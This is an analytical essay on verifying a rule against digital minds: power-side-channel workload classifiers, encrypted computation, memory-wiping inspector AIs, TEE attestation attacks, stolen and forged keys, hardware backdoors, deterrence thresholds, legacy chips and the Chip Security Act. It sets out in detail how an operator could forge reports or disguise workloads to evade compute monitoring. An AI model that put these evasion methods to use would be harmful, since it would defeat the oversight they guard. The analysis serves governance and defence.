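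Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to a GPU's power cable. Using five seconds of data, their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, on one H200 and with models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. That last figure rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that looked for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights.

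None of these classifiers is designed to detect minds, and they would classify a fleet of agents as inference. But they could help detect one marker, learning while working. Both groups found it hardest to detect the disguise that mixes small weight updates into long stretches of ordinary inference, and an agent that learned while it worked might look much the same. A verifier could use such a classifier to check an operator's claim that its agents never learn on the job.

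False alarms would be a burden. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training. If all 10,000 chips were doing permitted work and the verifier tested each one once, it would get about 300 false alarms.

Brain emulations raise the opposite problem, since a classifier might file them under non-AI work and ignore them. The non-AI programs in Rahman and Tajdari's tests included simulations of interacting bodies, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, which say little about how a simulated cortex would register. The options that Baker and colleagues give for non-AI programs on AI chips, which compute accounting also needs, look different when the concern is minds:

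- The operator could move the work to ordinary processors. This frees the AI chips from suspicion, but an emulation that ran slowly on ordinary processors would still be a mind, on chips that nobody was watching.
- The operator could do the same task with a neural network. That might suit a weather forecast, but it gives the inspector a new and less transparent program to judge.
- The verifier could develop a special check for the program, such as re-running parts of it, or could classify it as non-AI from its code, its pattern of data movement or the layout of the cluster. For an AI treaty, the label "non-AI" would often end the inquiry. Under a rule on digital minds it would settle very little.
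- If the work is not sensitive, the operator could let inspectors read the program and data openly.

Open inspection is the most useful of these for detecting minds. A climate scientist can usually explain what every variable in a model represents, and outside experts could confirm that none of them stands for a neuron. They could also see if a "neuroscience simulation" had been loaded from a scan of a particular person's brain. Companies and military laboratories would object to showing their programs to a foreign government, so a regime might require openness only for programs that simulate nervous systems. Someone would then have to recognize such programs even when their owners called them something else.

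### Computing on encrypted data

Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. In the confidential mode that Asad and Grunseid tested, the chip still decrypts data to process it and can report which software it loaded.

Fully homomorphic encryption goes further, because the chip never decrypts the data. In a toy version, a customer wants to add 5 and 8 on someone else's computer without revealing either number. The customer adds a secret number to each, 347 to the 5 and 618 to the 8, and sends 352 and 626. The computer returns their sum, 978. The customer subtracts the two secret numbers, which total 965, and gets 13. Real schemes are far more complicated and support both addition and multiplication, which is enough to carry out any computation.

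A verifier could log every operation in such a workload, re-run it and match every result, yet see only encrypted numbers whose key might be in another country. If the customer encrypted the program along with the data, the verifier could not even tell what kind of program it was.

Fully homomorphic encryption is a poor way to hide a population of minds today, mainly because it has typically made computation thousands of times slower, and often much slower than that. If it slowed computation by a factor of 1,000, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have the useful capacity of ten, enough for ten minds that need a GPU each, or 1,000 minds if a hundred fit on one GPU. At a factor of a million, the whole cluster would do the work of one-hundredth of a GPU. Faster schemes or special-purpose chips could make the method more practical.

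Encryption also makes it harder to decide what counts as a mind. An encrypted program goes through very different steps from the same program in readable form, so if minds depend on those steps, an encrypted emulation might not be one. The regime could avoid this question by using an allowlist and refusing any encrypted job unless the customer proved, without revealing the key, that the program was on the list. Such a proof would add to an already very slow computation.

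### Inspectors and the power to inspect

The more closely a verifier examines a workload for minds, the more it learns about the workload's other contents. An agent's records might include medical questions, business plans and messages between political opponents. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect private hardware without leaking legitimate secrets. It would have full access to the machine, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

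Many of the tools this requires already have counterparts in compute verification. A chip could attest that it had loaded the public version of the inspector, a sealed auditing room could keep the inspector's observations from leaving, and a memory wipe could erase them. But a regime that banned digital minds would have to make an exception for the inspector. If 3,000 inspections each used a fresh copy and then erased it, the authorities would create and delete 3,000 minds to enforce a rule meant to protect minds. An inspector without a mind would avoid this problem but would be somewhat less accurate, if Hertel's result is any guide.

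An inspector that forgets everything it saw can still be abused through the questions it is asked. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one person from about a million, so a government that could choose its own questions could use the inspector to find a dissident. The rules would therefore have to include a published list of questions, fixed in advance. Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility that an AI could violate someone's privacy merely by thinking, for example by building an accurate model of the person's private thoughts. Deleting the model afterwards would limit the harm, but if the model were detailed enough, deleting it might be a mind crime.

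Rival states would each suspect the other's inspector. Bostrom and Shulman discuss the same problem for "treaty bots", AIs that enforce agreements. The two sides could build one together, but this fails if either can't spot a subtle flaw the other has planted. Or the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could examine it, but this fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough one.

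Monitoring can also concentrate power within a country. An authority that can see what every computer runs, and perhaps switch it off, could use this ability against journalists or competitors as easily as against people who abuse digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to jointly supervise and control any autonomous AI security force, with active measures against coups. Baker and colleagues recommend tools that keep confidential data from inspectors, thorough vetting of taps and sensors, and approval by several parties before anyone acts on a violation. They would also limit verification to large-scale computing, leaving small users alone.

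That last safeguard works badly for digital minds because it would exempt a person who runs one emulated prisoner on a home computer, the kind of hidden abuse that worried Bostrom and Shulman. Removing the exemption would affect few people if a mind needs a rack of expensive accelerators. But if a mind can run on a gaming computer, enforcing the rule everywhere would mean inspecting millions of homes, and a government unwilling to do that would have to tolerate some hidden minds.

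## Tampering and forged reports

The operator under inspection is in the best position to falsify the records of a workload. According to Gloria Z, the designers of trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly had in mind an opponent who administers the machine and controls its operating system. A cloud company can use locked cages and cameras to deter an employee who might open the machine, but under a treaty on digital minds, the operator being inspected controls the cages and cameras. The operator may also be a government with its own chip laboratories and influence over the manufacturer, and it could work on the machines undisturbed before the first inspector arrived.

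Cankaya points out that the operator could build a copy of the monitored site, secretly test ways of defeating the monitoring there, and use only those that worked reliably. At the real site, it would still have to get past every layer of protection at once.

### Forged reports from current servers

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that their equipment cost less than $1,000 and worked against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, even with an additional AMD protection switched on. Some of the keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

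The keys came from processors, but SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could also use them to compromise NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing and run AI workloads without any TEE protection. An operator could then send the verifier a convincing report about a protected server while running digital minds on its GPUs outside protected mode.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the researchers forged a TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements but still passed standard verification at Intel's highest level of trust. In related work a month earlier, they had used a forged report from an older Intel system to join a blockchain's test network, which then sent them a secret that only trusted machines should receive.

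Intel replied that it still considers physical attacks of this kind outside what its products promise to prevent. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigation. The Ritual engineer adds that no update to the processor's internal code could fix the problem, so it will last as long as the hardware does. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to withstand. The makers' position may be good enough for a bank that rents servers in a well-guarded building, but it is no use to a treaty verifier, who distrusts the party with access to the building.

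A second team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, published another attack in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team's device costs less than $200 to build and works against Intel and AMD server products. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine, and an operator has both. On an up-to-date TDX system, the team could make an attacker-controlled virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The genuine chip signs the false measurement, so there may be no stolen key to find.

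### What a stolen key is worth

Someone with a chip's attestation key can sign any measurement, with any nonce, without using the chip. An operator could report the approved register value of 804 every day for six months while the chip ran a thousand agents. Asking for reports at unpredictable times would not help, because the forger can answer immediately.

A verifier can make cheating with stolen keys more laborious, though not impossible, by keeping a list of declared chips and expecting one report from each. If it instead accepts any report with a valid certificate chain, one stolen key can stand in for any number of machines. With the list, a stolen key covers only the machine it came from, so an operator hiding 1,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would need keys from 125 servers. The Ritual engineer estimates that the October 2025 method takes about 15 minutes per server, so one person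 could collect all 125 keys in about 31 hours.

A leak of the manufacturer's certifying key would be much worse. Gloria Z notes that anyone able to certify a key can also produce valid reports for software that never ran. A forger with the manufacturer's key could create false identities for every chip on the verifier's list, and the verifier could no longer trust any report from the manufacturer's chips.

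The usual remedy is revocation, in which the manufacturer announces that it no longer vouches for certain keys or firmware versions and verifiers stop accepting them. This works well for software flaws, because the manufacturer can fix the flaw and certify the updated machines again. It has three weaknesses when an operator takes a key from its own machine:

- Someone has to discover the theft. Two conflicting reports from one chip would give it away, but a careful operator uses the key only to impersonate the machine it came from.
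- The verifier has to decide which old reports to discard. Those it received before the theft are still good, but it may not know when the theft happened.
- The operator can steal the replacement key in the same way.

Intel has published a scheme that would make recovery easier. Whoever controls a server signs a statement naming the identity of its processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity, which invalidates the old statement and any forgery that relies on it. The Ritual engineer considers this the most important near-term development, although Intel had not yet released the tools and AMD had announced nothing similar. In a treaty, however, the prover controls the server, so an inspector would have to sign the statement instead.

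Every affected blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could run its machines or started to do so. One joint project sends people to confirm that a given company holds a given processor, so every processor needs its own check. A treaty verifier can therefore trust a chip's report little more than the inspectors' knowledge of where the chip is and who has had access to it.

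Even a report signed with a sound key doesn't establish where the chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection that relies on attestation to a different machine after the user has verified a genuine one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems. Similarly, a verifier could learn that chip 17 is running approved software somewhere without learning whether it is the chip in rack 17.

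### Manufacturers, governments and altered chips

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA generated the keys in their chips, so a verifier has to trust that they did this honestly and kept the certifying keys safe. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on manufacturers from one country.

The reasons for distrust depend on which country is being inspected. If the United States is the prover, a Chinese verifier has to worry that the US government could make an American manufacturer certify false reports. If China is the prover and uses American chips, an American verifier has less reason to worry about the manufacturer, but China might fear that the chips leak its secrets or contain a hidden off-switch.

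The Ritual engineer suggests that the US government could use a national security letter to force a manufacturer to hand over keys for particular processors, but calls this speculative. These letters demand records and usually forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The suggestion assumes that manufacturers keep the keys and that a demand for records could cover them. A government willing to break its own treaty might not limit itself to ordinary legal procedures anyway.

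A manufacturer or government could also hide a change in the chip itself. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture would be in every chip of a production run. Laboratory attacks that edit or probe chips one at a time would be too expensive to repeat on thousands of them, but results from 2025 and 2026 show that some physical attacks cost less.

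Inspectors can look for altered chips by delayering a sample in a laboratory. Technicians remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design files. This destroys the chip. If an operator had altered 100 of its 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the factory had altered the whole run, one chip would be enough, provided the change was visible.

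Comparing images of a chip with its design files would not reveal some changes, such as the backdoor that researchers hid in the chemical treatment of a chip's transistors. The comparison also shows only that the factory built what the files describe, so if someone put the backdoor in the files, the images would still match. Engineers are developing ways to inspect chips without destroying them, which would allow much larger samples but would not solve either problem.

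If nobody stored the keys, there would be less need for trust. A chip with a physically unclonable function derives its key from tiny variations in its own silicon each time it needs the key. Probing the chip tends to destroy these variations, and the manufacturer has no list of keys to leak. The Ritual engineer describes a four-year research program to build a signing device that works this way.

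### Signatures that weaken with age

Reports can also become unreliable without any tampering. A digital signature is secure only until someone finds a fast way to forge it, and chips that rely on it may stay in use for many years. Ansari notes that when cryptography is built into the hardware, the only way to replace a weakened scheme is to replace the hardware. Each of Petrie's tiny security blocks, for example, checks licenses with one fixed signature scheme, and the factory writes the public keys into memory that nobody can change. A large enough quantum computer could forge signatures made with that scheme.

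A method for breaking the signature scheme would be worse than a stolen key, since a forger would not need physical access to any chip. Anyone with the method could imitate every chip that uses the scheme and forge the manufacturer's certificates and revocation notices.

The risk became more pressing in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it affects the signatures on attestation reports, so a verifier relying on those signatures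 should have a fallback.

That discovery is separate from Anthropic's research, published the same week, on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer cryptography meant to replace today's. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reports the agency's advice that organizations keep to its existing timetable for switching. In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), NCSC says cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. An update can bring software into line with such advice but cannot change a key fused into a chip.

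Chip companies have started to respond. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel will add post-quantum cryptography to TDX and drop the older SGX after its next generation of server processors. Intel will still support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. If a treaty began before the new chips were widespread, verifiers would have to accept many older ones.

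A verifier can limit the damage from forged signatures by collecting checkpoint hashes early. As far as is publicly known, quantum computers threaten hashes much less than today's signatures. Once the verifier has a checkpoint's hash, the operator can't substitute a different checkpoint, even if someone can later forge the signature that came with the hash. Where the firmware allows it, a chip could also use its old key to certify a newer kind of key, as long as it does so before the old scheme fails.

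### Making tampering visible

No current device is tamper-proof against a state with time and a good laboratory. A more modest aim is to make devices tamper-evident, so that even successful interference leaves traces. Ansari recommends different standards for different opponents. Companies trying to avoid fees or paperwork mostly attack software, and signed firmware can stop many of them. Well-funded groups can also buy tools for physical attacks, so the aim is to make cheating cost more than compliance. Against states, Ansari proposes the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors rely on finding evidence of cheating rather than making it impossible.

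This approach includes seals and enclosures that erase their keys when opened. Cankaya doubts that they will be enough against a state in the foreseeable future and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will also watch the equipment. Large cloud companies already have armed guards, biometric checks and round-the-clock surveillance, but these protect the operator from outsiders. A verifier needs protection from the operator, so it has to control some of the guards and cameras. Cankaya suggests teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch each other.

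To cheat, an operator would have to make the verifier's devices send plausible hashes that still match the operator's stored data in a later audit. Switching the devices off would not work, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped arriving. Forging a chip's report would not work either if a separate device on the cable had recorded the traffic.

Devices from rival suppliers make that harder still, but they also add places where secrets can leak. The Ritual engineer explains that a false result escapes detection only if every machine doing the work is dishonest, but a single dishonest machine can reveal a secret they all hold. If three independent devices each have a 10% chance of being under an adversary's control, the chance that the adversary controls all three is 0.1%, but the chance that it controls at least one is 27%. The optical splitters and sealed rooms in Cankaya's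 design are meant to give the verifier the benefit of extra devices without exposing the prover to the extra leaks.

Small, open designs make each device easier to check. Gloria Z mentions OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which publish designs for security chips, and some of these designs are already in commercial products. Experts from both sides could study the same designs, but they would still have to establish that the factory followed them, and outsiders still have difficulty examining factories and supply chains.

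Engineers can also write a mathematical proof that the firmware on such a device meets its specification, and a computer can check every step. Cankaya argues that no other method is secure against every kind of software attack, and that only a very simple device leaves attackers few enough openings. The hashing device on a network cable or the guarantee processor beside an accelerator would be good candidates, since each has a small, fixed job.

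These proofs cover only the properties someone has written down, and they assume that the hardware follows its instructions. For example, a proof that a program can never crash with a memory error does not show that it hashes the right data. Even a perfect proof of the firmware would not have prevented the physical attacks of 2025, which no update to the processor's internal code can fix.

### When detection deters

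Since some tampering will probably succeed, the regime also has to discourage people from trying it. Cankaya relies on a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a covert adversary is willing to cheat only if it is likely to stay hidden. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss the cheater suffers if it is caught, and *G* is what it gains by cheating. If the loss is worth 100 and the gain 30, a detection chance above 30% is enough. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying after every failure, but a covert one loses everything the first time a failure exposes it.

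This argument is strongest for large violations. Suppose each server an operator tampers with brings a 1% chance of discovery, through a broken seal, a camera or a technician who talks. If the risks are independent, tampering with 125 servers brings a 72% chance of discovery, while hiding one mind on one server brings only a 1% chance.

In practice, checks also fail for innocent reasons. A hash may not match because someone falsified a record, but also because a stray particle flipped a bit in memory or the audit software mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya warns that a verifier deters nobody if it excuses every fault as a malfunction, and that the agreement soon collapses if it treats every fault as a violation. The mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction shows how much harm a confident reading of ambiguous evidence can do.

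Tampering is harder to detect when records can also fail by accident. Suppose the verifier makes 3,000 checks a month and one honest record in a thousand fails by accident. An honest operator then has about three failures a month, while an operator who also falsifies one record in a thousand has about six.

| Failures in a month that trigger an accusation | Chance that an honest operator reaches this | Chance that the cheating operator reaches this |
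|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 95% | 99.8% |
| 7 or more | 3.4% | 39% |
| 9 or more | 0.4% | 15% |

If accidents never happened, a single failure would prove cheating, and a cheater would have at least one in 95% of months. With accidents, a threshold of nine failures rarely leads to false accusations, but the 15% chance of detection is too low to deter a cheater who gains 30 by cheating and loses 100 if caught. A threshold of seven would deter this cheater, but the verifier would also accuse an honest operator about once every two and a half years.

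Waiting helps, because over a year the honest operator would have about 36 failures and the cheating one about 72, which a verifier would seldom confuse. Reducing the rate of accidents would also help. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn how it typically fails, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a clear finding of either error or malice. The operator has a motive to cause extra faults during the testing period, so that later faults look normal.

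The deterrence argument also depends on someone imposing the penalty. Under a treaty on AI development, a rival state has a strong reason to respond to a violation, because a secretly trained model could threaten its security. A hidden population of suffering minds may threaten no other country, so the other parties might do little more than protest. A powerful state could expect this, and if its expected loss is close to zero, even certain detection will not deter it.

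Some people might also want the act itself rather than a later profit. A company that secretly trains a model usually needs time afterwards to profit from it, so discovery a few months later can still spoil the plan. But a person who wants to torment an emulated enemy has what they wanted as soon as it happens. Very large penalties might deter someone like this, but only if they care what happens to them afterwards.

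Late detection also helps the victims less, because it can't undo what happened to them. If a verifier needs a year to distinguish cheating from accidents, a thousand hidden minds will have lived through a thousand years of experience at human speed, or ten thousand years if they run at ten times human speed. Mechanisms that stop unapproved work, such as expiring licenses, are therefore more useful to a regime that protects minds than to an AI treaty, even though a state may eventually defeat them.

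Raising the penalty to make up for a low chance of detection gives operators more reason to delete the minds when inspectors announce a visit, because the minds themselves may be the evidence of the crime. The law could punish deletion more severely than the original violation, but prosecutors would then have to prove that the deleted minds had existed.

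## Chips without the mechanism

An operator does not need to steal a key or forge a report if its chips never had a key. Chips made without the security features that a verification scheme relies on are called legacy chips, so which chips count as legacy depends on the scheme.

If a scheme needs only a signed report of the loaded software, the A100 is a legacy chip, because NVIDIA introduced the protected mode that supports this with the later Hopper generation. If the scheme also needs encrypted traffic between the GPUs in a server, Hopper chips are legacy chips too, and only Blackwell and later chips qualify. If it needs signed logs of every job, a guarantee processor or Petrie's security blocks, every chip now in use is a legacy chip.

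### What can be added later

| Method | Chips it suits | What it can add | What it can't add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware or software update | Chips that already have a secret key and accept only signed firmware | Replies about location, logs, license checks | New circuits, or a burned-in key the chip never had |
| Taps and sensors | Almost any chip in a building the verifier can enter | Records of traffic and power use | A view of work that stays inside a group of chips |
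| Sealed enclosure with a second processor | Server chips that engineers can remount | Memory snapshots, control over which chips connect | Protection for the period before sealing |
| Replacement | All | Any feature the new chip has | Speed |

Updates are the cheapest method and can do a lot. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, points out that prototypes of location checking already work on the H100. But an update can only use the circuits and keys already on the chip. The operator also has to install it, and could restore the old firmware after an inspection unless the hardware rejects older versions.

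Baker and colleagues think external devices could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, because engineers can attach some of them to chips that are not secure. The strongest network taps would still need redesigned hardware around the chip. A sealed enclosure such as FlexHEG would take longer to prepare, perhaps almost two years.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At that price, replacing the GPUs in a hall of 10,000 would cost about $310 million. Cankaya's target for an external system is 1–10% of the hardware's price, or about $3 million to $31 million for the same hall.

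Scher and colleagues therefore plan for a long period without any mechanism on the chips. States would first locate existing AI chips and move them into monitored facilities, where inspectors would have continuing physical access. Chips with tamper-resistant features would gradually make the inspections less intrusive. For an agreement on digital minds, inspectors would have to do more than count the chips and prevent their removal, because the minds could run on chips that stay in the facility.

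### Eight years, or five and a half

Ansari quotes an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and about 4 more years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 20% chance that digital minds will exist by 2030.

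Replacing the world's AI chips within four years is plausible because the stock grows so fast that new chips soon outnumber the old ones. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Suppose that this rate holds, that it also held in the past, and that every chip sold from year 0 on carries the mechanism. If year 0's sales are 100 units of computing power, the sales of the years before were 40, 16, 6.4 and so on, which add up to about 67. Years 0 and 1 together bring 350 new units, so after two years the older chips make up 67 of 417 units, or 16%. After four years they make up 67 of about 2,600, or 2.6%. In general, if sales grow by a factor *g* each year, the older chips' share after *n* years is

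1 / *g*^*n*

The calculation leaves out retirements, which would lower the share further if owners scrapped their old chips. If they sold them instead, the chips would still exist and be harder to track.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If growth dropped to 1.5-fold a year from year 0, older chips would still hold 31% of capacity after two years and 12% after four.

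The other assumption, that every new chip carries the mechanism, depends on a few companies making nearly all new chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the mechanisms. If manufacturers outside the agreement supplied 10% of new capacity, the share of capacity without the mechanism would be about 12% after four years and would never fall below 10%.

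### Why a small share can hold many minds

The old chips do as much work in year 4 as they did in year 0. Their share falls only because other people have bought more chips. For a rule on training, a verifier could still reasonably ignore the last 2.6%, because a developer that wants to compete at the frontier needs a large part of the newest hardware.

Better software can also let the same chip run more minds. This illustration assumes an older stock of 10 million H100s, one GPU per mind in year 0, and software that cuts the computing each mind needs to a third of the previous year's level each year.

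| Year | Older chips' share of capacity | Older chips | Minds they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 million | 10 million |
| 2 | 16% | 10 million | 90 million |
| 4 | 2.6% | 10 million | 810 million |

A threefold gain is small compared with the gains in language models. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running one at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall must come from newer chips, which don't make an old chip more efficient, and some from smaller models that do the same tasks. It is unknown whether a digital mind could shrink in the same way. An emulated brain might not, if its fidelity to the original brain is what makes it a mind.

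New chips have been improving faster at running agents than at raw arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the chip stock's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. If that pace held, older chips would provide about 5% of the total capacity for running agents after two years and 0.2% after four, though they could still run as many agents as before.

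In Shiller's scenario for 2030, a legacy share of 2.6% could support about 11 billion digital minds.

### Where the chips are

To guard, retrofit or replace legacy chips, a verifier has to know where they are. Few companies make the chips, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking them from the factory rather than searching for outside signs of secret data centers, such as heat and power use. Inspectors would count the chips at a known starting point and then use cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location.

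A location report works by timing. Servers in several places each send the chip a nonce, which it signs and returns. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. The signing key is again the weak point, because someone who extracts it can have a computer near the server answer for a chip on a different continent.

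Much of the world's capacity is concentrated in a few companies and countries, which helps. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

Smugglers handle some of the rest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of an H100, that is at most about 96,000 GPUs.

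On December 3, 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that NVIDIA is investigating its Singapore-based customer Megaspeed. NVIDIA has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but some attempts to inspect shipments were refused. The US Justice Department is also investigating.

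### The Chip Security Act

The main American response is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to be able to show that advanced chips have not been diverted to forbidden countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a campaigner with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department could choose among methods including inspections at the buyer's site and location checks by timed signals. Exporters would also have to report any evidence of tampering and any chip whose location they could not confirm.

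Rehman objects that the inspections are only "periodic", which would allow an operator to prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors visit at short notice for this reason. The deadlines are also long. The basic mechanisms would become compulsory within a year of the bill becoming law. Commerce would then have two years to assess stronger ones and two more to require them. If the bill passed in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

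The bill had not become law by December 5, 2026, but it was close. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) writes that this was the last approval needed and that Congress would release the text within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Another of the bills would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China's government denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

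Technical feasibility is no longer the main dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays his account and adds that NVIDIA already offers customers a voluntary tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a chip is in.

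A stronger objection is that foreign governments may distrust tracked chips and buy from other countries instead, a worry described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Those purchases would add to the share of new chips without the mechanism, and that share never shrinks.

Even if it works as intended, the Act would do only a small part of what a rule on digital minds needs. It covers chips exported or transferred abroad, so the 72% of recent capacity installed in the United States would mostly fall outside it. Chips already abroad appear to fall outside it too, unless they change hands. The bill allows Commerce to record the location and user of every exported chip, which would amount to a partial registry, but does not require it to. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because a later treaty could use it.

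The Act also barely addresses chips that stop responding. Under the strictest option, a GPU signals its location when it comes online, so a chip that stays offline looks the same as a broken one. A license that expires when no reply arrives would solve this, but *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft bill avoids mandatory off-switches. The bill also leaves reports on the chips' activity for later study, so a chip could answer every signal correctly from an approved building while running a thousand minds.

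### Limits designed for training

CSIS also notes that the draft excludes consumer hardware. AI agreements generally exclude small users too, which matters little when the target is frontier training.

Even one of the strictest proposals, the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Training a frontier model on 16 H100s would take centuries, but they could run 16 minds that need a GPU each, or 1,600 if a hundred fit on one GPU. An operator with 1,000 sites of 16 H100s each could run between 16,000 and 1.6 million minds without exceeding the limit at any site.

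Splitting a training run in this way is difficult because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Engineers are getting better at it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Running independent minds at separate sites doesn't require these advances, because the minds don't have to exchange data. A thousand emulated people could each run in a different basement and live in a separate simulated house.

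The treaty would also allow much of this activity inside the monitored facilities. Because it is meant to keep today's AI available, it would let chips run existing models, and someone could build a population of minds on one of those models.

A regime on digital minds could lower the limit from 16 GPUs to one. It would then have to register every advanced AI chip, including those in universities, hospitals and small companies, and would still leave out gaming computers.

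### Personal computers

A high-end gaming graphics card can do roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. If a mind needs 10¹³ operations a second, the card could run ten at once, as long as they fit in its memory. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶ as its rough unit for a human brain. If a mind needs that many, the card could run it at a hundredth of human speed, and the mind would live through less than four days in a year.

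A lasting ban would arguably have to reach personal computers, because better software keeps reducing the computing that a given mind needs. If that requirement fell to a third every year, the card that now runs a mind at a hundredth of human speed would run it at full speed in a little over four years. A ban limited to data centers would then cover a shrinking share of the hardware that could run minds. To make the ban last, governments would have to control, confiscate or replace every capable computer and prevent anyone from making uncontrolled ones. Few people who support limits on AI intend controls this broad.

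The argument depends on how far software can improve. A mind presumably needs some minimum of computation, and if that minimum is more than a home computer can do, a regime could exempt home computers. If it is less, better software will eventually let people run minds at home.

But an incomplete ban can still do good, as Saad argues in *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*. A law that bound only the five largest American owners of AI computing would cover about 71% of the world's capacity, without a treaty or home inspections. Companies that want to sell the labor of millions of minds would need capacity on that scale and would be the easiest to find. A hobbyist, who has to pay for the electricity, has little reason to run more than a few.

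Saad also thinks that small obstacles can have surprisingly large effects. Here, an obstacle could work well when people make minds rather than when they run them. Running a mind may need only a graphics card, but training a large model takes a data center, and scanning a whole brain would take a specialized laboratory. If no mind leaks from either, people at home will have little to run. Saad suggests that companies could also steer their research toward systems with fewer markers of a possible mind, which would make a leaked model less likely to be a mind. The protection fails permanently once a mind leaks, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

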